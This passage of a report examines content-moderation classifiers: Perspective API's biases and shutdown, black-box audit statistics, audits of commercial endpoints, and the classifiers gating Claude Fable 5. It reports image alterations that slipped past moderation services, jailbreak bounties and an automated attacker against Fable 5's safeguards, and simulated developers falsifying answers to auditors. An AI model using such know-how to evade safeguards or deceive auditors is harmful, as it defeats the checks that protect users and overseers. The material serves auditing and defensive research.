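Some developers used Perspective to score a language model's training data and removed the text it flagged before training. Hartmann and colleagues cite papers by Google and DeepMind that describe this filtering, and a related method at Cohere. After training, researchers also used Perspective to score what the model wrote.

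This arrangement hides both false positives and false negatives. Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, so the filter removes a disproportionate share of such text and the model learns less about how some communities write. The final test does not reveal this gap, because a model that rarely produces such language scores well. Perspective also tends to miss hate speech that relies on hints and background knowledge. The filter lets this text through, so the model can learn to imitate it, and the final test misses it again. Human readers or an independent classifier would be more likely to notice either problem.

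Researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and tested them on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. On these benchmarks, a classifier that repeats Perspective's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them.

The extent of the damage is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for the loop as qualitative and did not measure the loop's effect on any particular model.

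### Why German text scored higher

Outsiders with access to an endpoint can often show that it is biased without being able to find out why. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran almost 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries through Perspective. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

To test whether German speakers had simply tweeted more rudely, the team took 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that machine translation hadn't just softened the swearing. The results were similar when the team translated Italian tweets into German and English. Even summaries of Wikipedia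 articles scored higher in German than in English.

At Jigsaw's recommended threshold of 0.7, a website would have removed ten times more of the vaccine tweets in German than in English translation.

More than 10% of the German scores also fell on a few values that repeated to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues first suspected letters such as ä and ü, but German tweets without these letters showed the same pattern, and Swedish tweets, which also contain ä and ö, did not. They then trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated values, but neither did better than chance.

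They could not investigate further with black-box access. They could have used the weights to look for where in the network different German texts began to produce the same result, and the training data to check whether the German comments came from unusually hostile forums or had unusually strict raters. Rieder and Skop had found no information about the German data, and the only model card Jigsaw had published was for the English toxicity model. An imbalance in the data, strict raters and a software error would each need a different fix, and nobody outside Google could tell which had caused the problem.

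The bias also casts doubt on earlier research. Hoseini and colleagues, for example, used Perspective to study Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones. The scores alone cannot show how much of that difference came from the messages and how much from the tool.

### The shutdown and the archive

In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked, "What if Google decides to stop the project altogether?" Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to shut down Perspective API to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped taking applications for access and for larger quotas after February 2026, so researchers without an account were shut out about ten months before everyone else. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

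Hartmann and colleagues used the remaining time to build an archive. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent Perspective the contents of 77 public datasets and obtained scores for 5.9 million texts. For each text, the archive contains six scores, the language, the time of the query and an identifier that links it to the original dataset. It leaves out the texts, partly because some datasets restrict redistribution. Users have to fetch the texts from the original sources, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

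The archive keeps several kinds of research possible. Developers of a new classifier can compare it with Perspective on the same texts. Because the archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, researchers can measure how far the scores have drifted since 2020. It also has more than 50,000 German posts from one collection, so researchers could check whether the strange repeated values still appeared in 2026.

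But the archive cannot score anything new. Nobody will be able to repeat the translation test on other tweets, for instance, because that requires scores for new translations. The archive also cannot recover the version of the model that a 2019 study used. It records the model as it was over one summer, and the model may have changed during that time. Hartmann and colleagues had no version number to record, only the time of each query, so they would have had difficulty detecting an update halfway through.

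### What Jigsaw did well, and what researchers did badly

Free access made much of this research possible, including research critical of Perspective. Nogara and colleagues scored more than five million tweets, which few social scientists could have afforded at commercial prices.

Perspective was also more open than most of its rivals. Jigsaw's *Research* lists a dataset of about two million comments with toxicity labels, another of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia, three public competitions and code for measuring bias. Jigsaw's researchers reported the problem with "I am a gay man" themselves, and the company then ran a competition on the subject. Rieder and Skop judged that this material went much further than what large platforms usually provide, but they noticed that Jigsaw published less over time. Hartmann and colleagues warn against taking the volume of criticism as a sign that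 Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

Researchers were responsible for some of the failures. Jigsaw offered Perspective as a measure of toxicity, but many studies used it to measure hate speech or political incivility without explaining why it was suitable. When Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of incivility, the best F1 score at any threshold was 33%.

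Researchers also chose thresholds without saying why, or did not report them at all. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 on that dataset really did mean a 70% chance that a comment was toxic. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with the same score is toxic would be

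(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.048

The chance is about 4.5%. A researcher who counted every comment above 0.7 as toxic could therefore greatly overstate the amount of abuse on the forum.

Better habits would have prevented these mistakes, and recording the date of each query would have made drift easier to spot. But researchers still could not have gone back to an earlier version of the model.

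### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools. They set out ten requirements, five technical and five about governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for | The problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version behind every result | Silent retraining |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Vague definitions that invited misuse |
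| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | It scored each text in isolation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that show how far people agree | Scores showed the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language | An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97 |
| Independence | Open-source tools that no single company controls, kept separate from what they evaluate | Google controlled the tool, which served as both filter and examiner |
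| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling rules | Outsiders could not trace biases to a cause |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with affected communities, with disagreements on record | One label replaced the raters' differing views |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published fixes | Systematic errors could go undetected |
| Sustainability | Several funders | One company could end the service |

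The guard models in the previous section meet only some of these requirements. Their weights stay fixed, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that users of models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can supply their own definition of harm in the prompt, so another team needs the exact wording to repeat the test. The researchers conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid.

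The requirements can also conflict with privacy. A tool that considers who is speaking to whom has to process more personal data, and publishing details about the people who labelled the training data could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues have not estimated what such a tool would cost, and they know of no lasting way to fund it. They based the requirements on the failures of one service and have not tested them on a working replacement.

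There is a precedent for a company handing over a research tool instead of closing it. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presented a platform on which people try to fool AI models, and the examples that succeed go into new, harder tests. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, the page for the original code, now directs contributors to MLCommons.

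Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to do something similar, either by handing Perspective to another organisation or by releasing the models for each language and the instructions for raters. But Dynabench was an easier case because it was open-source software for collecting test examples, whereas Perspective is a set of trained models, some of which Jigsaw built with private data. The *New York Times* alone shared 16 million moderated comments. Google may not be free to pass on everything, so Hartmann and colleagues ask only for what ownership permits. A new host would also have to pay for the computing, and Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Releasing the weights without running a service would cost much less and would let researchers repeat old studies, provided the release included old versions.

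### Fixed versions at OpenAI

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is an obvious replacement for Perspective, since it is also free. OpenAI lists a dated snapshot of the model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, as well as an alias, omni-moderation-latest, behind which the model can change. Hartmann and colleagues object that the endpoint offers only the alias, which is wrong, or at least out of date. They may have been misled by OpenAI's main moderation guide, which uses the alias in its examples.

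A researcher can therefore pin the model today, but not permanently. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 28 April 2025 that it would retire the previous-generation model, text-moderation-007. Six months later it shut down the model and its alias, text-moderation-stable. Anyone who had pinned a study to that version can no longer rerun it. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but reserves the right to act faster for safety or legal reasons.

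Six months is enough time for a company to switch its software to a new model, but it is short for academic research, where peer review alone can take longer and a second team may start work only after the paper appears. Researchers who use the endpoint can partly protect their work by naming the snapshot, publishing the raw scores with the date of each query, and rescoring a control set to check that the pinned model has not changed. Once OpenAI retires the snapshot, other teams will still be able to recheck calculations based on the published scores, but they will not be able to recheck the scores themselves.

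## Auditing a moderation endpoint from the outside

Researchers who test a moderation endpoint normally have black-box access, which means they send content and read what comes back. With enough test texts, they can measure how often the service errs and whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, but they can seldom find out why. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links the demand for black-box methods to competition between AI companies, which has made the companies more secretive about their data and models.

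### From test texts to error rates

Suppose an auditor suspects that an endpoint flags harmless comments about Muslims more often than harmless comments about Christians. She could collect real comments about both groups, ask people to label them, and compare the false positive rates. But if the comments about Muslims include more borderline cases, the rates may differ even if the endpoint is fair.

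Matched pairs avoid this problem. The auditor takes a harmless sentence, such as "My Muslim neighbour teaches chemistry", and replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" in a copy. If the endpoint scores the first at 0.30 and the second at 0.05, only the name of the group can explain the difference. She needs many pairs, because the result for one may depend on incidental wording. She must also exclude sentences that evoke a stereotype about only one of the groups. The method works best with harmless text, because an insult aimed at one group often makes little sense about another.

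Most endpoints return several category scores, so an auditor must decide which categories count and what threshold to apply. She then compares recall and the false positive rate across groups. She publishes the results with the texts, the raw scores and the date of each query, in case the provider retrains the model without announcing it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

### How many texts are enough

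To detect a difference between two error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, an auditor needs roughly this many texts in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

This gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the standard values for those two percentages. If the endpoint wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts about one group and 8% about the other, the formula gives

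7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055 texts per group

Smaller gaps take many more texts to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap. Distinguishing 5% from 6% takes about 8,150 texts per group.

Matched pairs reduce the number of queries needed. The sample size then depends on how often the endpoint flags one member of a pair and passes the other. If it flags only the Muslim version in 4% of pairs and only the Christian version in 1%, the gap is again three percentage points. But the auditor needs only about 7.84 × 0.05 / 0.0009 ≈ 436 pairs, or 872 queries instead of 2,110.

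An auditor who compares many groups needs even more texts. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. The auditor can reduce that chance by dividing the 5% threshold by eight, which raises the requirement in the first example from 1,055 to about 1,720 texts per group.

If a test finds no failures in *n* independent tries, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tries without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 errors a day on a platform with a million such posts daily. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes 300,000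 tries without a failure.

The rule assumes that the auditor draws the texts at random from the kind of content she wants to describe. It does not apply to an attacker, who searches for the rare text that gets through.

### Two audits of hate speech detection

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested text endpoints from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on four datasets. Its preliminary results showed that all four often missed implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. Google's endpoint flagged far too much harmless text. Amazon's endpoint classified 92% of one set of public comments correctly, but the researchers suspected that Amazon had trained on that dataset.

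The following year, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) published a much larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, which added Perspective as a fifth service and used more than five million queries. They measured error rates on about 105,000 English texts, both overall and for eight groups of people. They ran this part in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. The table shows results for two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, and ToxiGen contains implicit hate speech, much of it machine-written.

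| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% (probably 3.3%) | 33.2% (probably 56.0%) |
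| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's published figures for ToxiGen cannot be right. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The published rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. The 2024 paper lists 33.2% of harmless texts as flagged and 56.0% of hateful ones as missed, which does not match the reported accuracy either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% match both the reported accuracy and the reported F1 score, so the two numbers were probably swapped and their decimal points misplaced. OpenAI's endpoint therefore probably missed more than half of the implicit hate speech.

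The threshold may explain much of this. On ToxiGen, OpenAI had an 87% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, the best result of the five. A customer who used a lower threshold could catch more of the hate speech but would also get more false alarms.

Hartmann and colleagues chose 34 pairs of terms and built 25,738 matched sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from real posts. Most minority groups got higher hate scores than the majority group in the same sentence, though often only slightly. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall, while Amazon's showed the most, in harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. Sentences about Latinos mostly scored lower than the same sentences about white people, possibly because the services were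 trained on too few examples of hate speech against Latinos.

The researchers also tried to explain the errors with SHAP, a method that hides different words in a text and queries the endpoint again each time to estimate how much each word adds to the score. They sorted a sample of about 2,000 errors by hand. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 27% of the reasons they recorded for Microsoft's false positives and 6% of those for Perspective's.

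This check also exposed errors in the test data. Depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the codes for supposedly harmless texts recorded that the text was hateful. Small differences between services may therefore reflect errors in the labels more than differences between the endpoints.

### An audit of image moderation

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori et al., July 2026) used about 600,000 queries to test whether three image-moderation services still flag unsafe pictures after simple alterations. The services were OpenAI's endpoint, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch.

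Of 1,000 pornographic images, OpenAI's service flagged 912, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. After one kind of alteration, Amazon's service passed 44% of the images it had flagged before, OpenAI's 8% and Google's 6%. Another kind got 30% or more past each of the three, although the altered images remained fairly similar to the originals.

The gap between Amazon and the other two is far too large to be chance, but the gap between OpenAI (8.1%) and Google (6.3%) could be. Detecting a difference that small with independent samples would take about 3,160 images per service by the formula above, and the researchers had fewer than 1,000. They used the same images for all three services, which helps, but the ranking of OpenAI and Google is still uncertain.

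Alecci and colleagues counted only images that a service had flagged in their original form, because they did not trust the labels in some datasets. Their percentages therefore measure how stable a service's decisions are and leave out whatever the service missed, such as the 88 original images that OpenAI's endpoint passed.

Amazon and Google charge for their services, so the researchers ran their larger tests only on OpenAI's free endpoint. There they found that alterations worked best on images of self-harm and worst on violent ones. The study therefore examined OpenAI's service most thoroughly, and it doesn't show whether the other two have the same weakness.

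### Money and time

A basic audit is cheap. With eight groups and a comparison group, and 1,055 harmless and 1,055 harmful texts for each, it needs 18,990 texts. The table is based on 300 characters per text and the prices and rate limits that Hartmann and colleagues listed for 2024, except for OpenAI, where it uses the current free-tier limit of 5,000 requests a day. Other providers may have changed their terms since, and labelling the texts costs extra.

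| Service | Price | Cost of the audit | Time for the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | $0.0001 per 100 characters | $6 | 16 minutes |
| Google Natural Language | $0.0005 per 100 characters | $28 | 32 minutes |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | $0.40 per 1,000 calls | $8 | 32 minutes |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Free | Free | 4 days |
| Perspective, until it closes | Free | Free | 5 hours |

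Explaining errors takes far more queries than counting them. The SHAP analysis took more than a million queries, and for Perspective and Microsoft's endpoint it required two weeks of continuous requests. At the prices above, five million queries of 300 characters, spread evenly over the five services, would cost about $2,200. A funded laboratory can afford that more easily than a volunteer group or a newspaper.

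For a free service, the rate limit matters more than the price. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues listed a limit of 25 queries a second for OpenAI's endpoint, which allows a million queries in 11 hours. On today's free tier, a million queries would take 200 days. At that rate, Alecci and colleagues would have needed about four months for their 600,000 queries, so they presumably had a higher limit.

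Auditors can also use an endpoint's earlier scores to choose their next queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, trained two small stand-in models that both reproduced the scores an endpoint had given so far. One made the gap between two groups as large as those scores allowed, and the other made it as small as possible. They then queried the endpoint on the texts where the two models disagreed most, retrained both models with the new scores, and repeated this until the models' estimates of the gap nearly matched.

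On hate speech, the method came within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. However, the researchers ran this test on a local model that they had deliberately made very biased. The reduction was smaller when they tested how a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged people's occupations from short biographies. There, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 to come within 0.02, and 148 instead of 212 to come within 0.05.

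The method also needs numeric scores, a large pool of labelled texts and a lot of computing, because the auditor has to retrain the stand-ins repeatedly. At Google's 2024 price, 5,956 texts of 300 characters cost about $9, so the computing could easily cost more than the queries it saves. The method makes more sense for an auditor who faces a tight rate limit or wants to repeat the same audit across many groups or after every update.

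### What the answers leave hidden

In *Lost in Moderation*, Google's endpoint flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It also flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, yet the matched pairs did not show the strong bias against Muslims that this would predict. The researchers suggested that the endpoint was reacting to related words, such as "Islam", and called for further research. As with Perspective's high scores for German, outsiders could not trace the cause without the weights and the training data.

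Access to the training data would also show whether Amazon had trained on the comments its endpoint classified so accurately. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a way to test from outside whether a language model was trained on a given text, using far fewer queries than earlier methods. But the method is for language models, and a moderation endpoint that returns only scores gives an auditor much less information.

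Auditors can measure less when an endpoint returns coarse output. Google SafeSearch returns a likelihood level, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number. Alecci and colleagues had to choose their own cutoff, and counted "likely" and above as flagged. An auditor can check what share of the images at each level are harmful, but cannot test thresholds between the levels. If a service returns only a verdict, outsiders cannot measure its calibration.

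*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying an AI system is not enough to audit it rigorously. The possible inputs are too numerous to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape what they find. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that there are none. An auditor with the model's weights can use gradients to search for failures much more efficiently, and can look inside the model for evidence that a kind of failure is absent.

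One objection to black-box audits is that auditors cannot study a system's parts, such as its input and output filters, separately. This objection is much weaker for a moderation endpoint, which is a filter that customers can query on its own, but it applies fully to built-in classifiers.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors inspect models through a secure interface or on the company's premises. They also want auditors to have documentation and training data, since many problems start there and the weights alone may not reveal them.

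Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They say its main advantage is that the evidence clearly belongs to the system under test. A problem in the training data may never affect the finished model, but a wrong answer from the endpoint is indisputably the system's own. Auditors can also use the same test on any provider's model and repeat it after an update, without requiring the provider to reveal trade secrets.

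Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. For instance, the auditor might presume that an endpoint has equal false positive rates for two groups, then ask whether the data are strong enough to reject that presumption. As in a court, the choice of presumption determines who has to prove what. The hypothesis being tested also determines what access the auditor needs. No set of queries can establish whether a developer followed good practice, for example, and Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is insufficient for such claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly treats black-box access as the minimum and recommends deeper access for high-stakes questions.

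In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps in average output between two groups, then trained other models to act as auditors and estimate the gaps. Provided the auditor model was reasonably large, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because an auditor can estimate a gap in average outputs from the outputs alone.

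The result was the opposite when the researchers simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting the false ones, however many queries they had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, also seeing the raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average, and full access to the internal layers improved it by roughly another 0.11.

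These classifiers were tiny, with five input features, and Goyal and colleagues designed the false answers to look plausible, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial endpoint. The experiment also left out a defence available to real auditors, who can sign up as ordinary customers and use fresh texts. A provider that does not know which queries belong to an audit cannot easily falsify its answers to them.

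The two sides therefore disagree less than one would expect from the titles of their papers. An auditor with black-box access can establish that an endpoint flags more harmless texts about one group than another, provided they can send enough queries. They need more than black-box access to find the cause, rule out rare failures or check answers from a provider who may be cheating.

### Permission to publish

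An auditor who has paid for the queries may still need to check whether she can publish the results. Cloud companies' terms often regulate benchmarks, though conditions on publishing them are milder than the bans on reviews that some antivirus makers once imposed.

The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, allow customers to test AWS services and publish the results on two conditions. Customers must disclose "all information necessary to replicate" the test, to Amazon and in the publication. They must also let Amazon test their own products and publish the results, a condition that hardly affects a university that sells no products.

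The first condition is good scientific practice for most audits, but it causes problems for adversarial ones. A researcher who withheld new attacks on Amazon's service to prevent misuse, as Young did with attacks on guard models, would arguably break the terms. Researchers who want to share a dataset whose licence forbids redistribution have a similar problem.

AWS applies stricter rules to services it labels as beta or preview. Customers must keep what they observe about these services confidential and may use it only for internal evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot publish an audit of a new moderation feature during its trial period, when criticism might be most useful to people deciding whether to rely on it.

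It is unclear whether auditors need Google's consent to publish test results for its moderation services. *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on a Google developer forum, cites a section of Google Cloud's terms that requires customers to get written consent before publishing benchmark results. The post concerns a database service, and Google may have changed the wording since. An auditor would have to read the current terms for the moderation services before publishing.

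Researchers have handled the question of permission to run such tests differently. Young avoided OpenAI's moderation endpoint because of the company's terms, while Alecci and colleagues made it the main subject of their audit. European law gives auditors little help. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the Act does not cover separate moderation services such as Perspective.

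## Classifiers inside deployed chatbots, tested by invitation

Outsiders can send text directly to a moderation endpoint, but they can reach a classifier built into a chatbot only through that chatbot. Companies let some people test these classifiers more closely, but usually choose the testers and set the terms.

### From a flagged request to a weaker answer

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra classifiers, went to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions lists four targets for these classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

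Anthropic screens for harmful cybersecurity requests in two stages. A probe, a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The software uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. The language model therefore processes only part of the traffic, but harmful requests that the probe misses never reach it. If the probe catches 95% of harmful conversations and the language model confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

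The probe works only with the model whose activations it reads. Anthropic trained a different probe for Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answered flagged requests when Fable 5 came out. Even if Anthropic published Fable 5's probe, outsiders would therefore need Fable 5's weights or activations to test it separately.

Anthropic modelled this design on its earlier Constitutional Classifiers, which are named after their constitution, a set of written rules for what to allow and what to block. Before it retrained the biology classifier in August, Anthropic consulted experts and rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail. Someone who cannot see the constitution cannot tell whether a question was wrongly blocked because of a rule or because the classifier misapplied one.

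Anthropic handles flagged requests differently in its apps and its API. In the apps, the weaker model answers and the user sees a notice. The API by default refuses the request and states a category, though developers can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. A provider can also keep the same model but make its answers worse. Anthropic initially did this for requests about AI development, without telling the user.

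The cybersecurity classifiers have high recall on undisguised requests. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark where the task is to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, and the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work by then.

### One test, several scores

Suppose that a model would score 80% on a biology test and its weaker fallback 50%. If the classifiers reroute 60% of the questions, and these are no harder than the rest, the result is

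0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

An evaluator gets 32% if she counts every rerouted question as a failure and 80% if she leaves those questions out. If the rerouting is visible, she can publish both figures alongside the overall score of 62% and explain all three. If it is silent, she sees only the 62%, which could also come from a model that scores 62% with no rerouting, or one that scores 70% with 40% of its questions rerouted.

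Even when rerouting is visible, evaluators can only partly correct for it. The 80% figure covers only the questions that the classifiers let through, and the rerouted ones may be harder or cover different topics. To find out how Fable 5 would have done on them, an evaluator would need Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted partners.

Outside evaluators ran into these problems as soon as Fable 5 came out, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to nearly 38% of the test. Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index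 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of the index's tasks triggered the classifiers.

Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking firm, found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The firm counted those answers as Fable 5's, and Fable 5 ranked first.

The results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, are slightly inconsistent. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which gives a combined pass rate of 21.0% by the formula above. They published 22.0%, which would be consistent with about 15% of tasks being rerouted. They may have counted tasks differently when the model changed partway through a task.

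These evaluators could separate the two models' work only because they searched for the switches. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Anthropic's own figures can also mislead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, while Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The two tests used different questions, and Anthropic ran its test with model switching active, so a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answered instead probably did not count as a refusal.

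The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation of Fable 5. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private test questions.

Results also go out of date when a provider retunes its classifiers. Anthropic's August update cut fallbacks by 85% in the company's own tests. The same cut on the imaginary biology test would lower the share of rerouted questions from 60% to 9% and raise the score from 62% to 77%, with no change to the model. Scores on a professional biology test would change less, because Fable 5 still sent dual-use topics such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*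 (2026).

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. Outsiders can still measure what an ordinary user receives if they date the test and report every switch.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5's classifiers for AI development initially worked differently from the others. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. One example in the card of the work affected was building the infrastructure to train large models.

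Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on most customers would be negligible, but the limits could apply to a large share of an AI laboratory's requests. If exactly 0.1% of organisations were affected and they sent an average amount of traffic, that share would be about 30%. It would be lower if they used Claude more than other customers.

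The announcement of Fable 5 did not mention these limits, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The announcement listed the other three categories and promised that users would be told whenever a weaker model took over. Readers could learn about the fourth only from the 319-page system card.

AI researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic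 rewrote the passage in the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". It now called this the wrong tradeoff, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

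Outsiders could not check the claim about false positives, because nobody could see which requests the silent version had flagged. The LessWrong post argues that this also removes a way to improve the classifier. Users who see a wrongful block can complain, and such complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise.

Safety researchers had particular reason to worry because much of their work involves training models or studying their internals, which can look like frontier development. The post's author asked friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use the model.

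Two users described false positives in the comments. One was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when Opus 4.8 took over. Its work was good enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without being told. The other asked how to organise debugging for a large program and got a cybersecurity flag, then asked again in a new chat and got help. These anecdotes give no error rate, but the first suggests how hard it would have been to detect a limit applied without notice from the answers alone.

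### Bounties and outside firms

Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran two bounties that paid people for finding flaws in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Participants looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all harmful tasks in an area at once.

In the public competition, people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with almost the same safeguards as Fable 5. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, but had found no universal jailbreak and completed only two individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. The private competition used Fable 5 itself and admitted only verified participants, whose 2,000 submissions all failed.

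These numbers are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic estimates that the public attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so most were probably small variations rather than separate, carefully planned attacks. Anthropic also lists two restrictions among its caveats. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could return to earlier points, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

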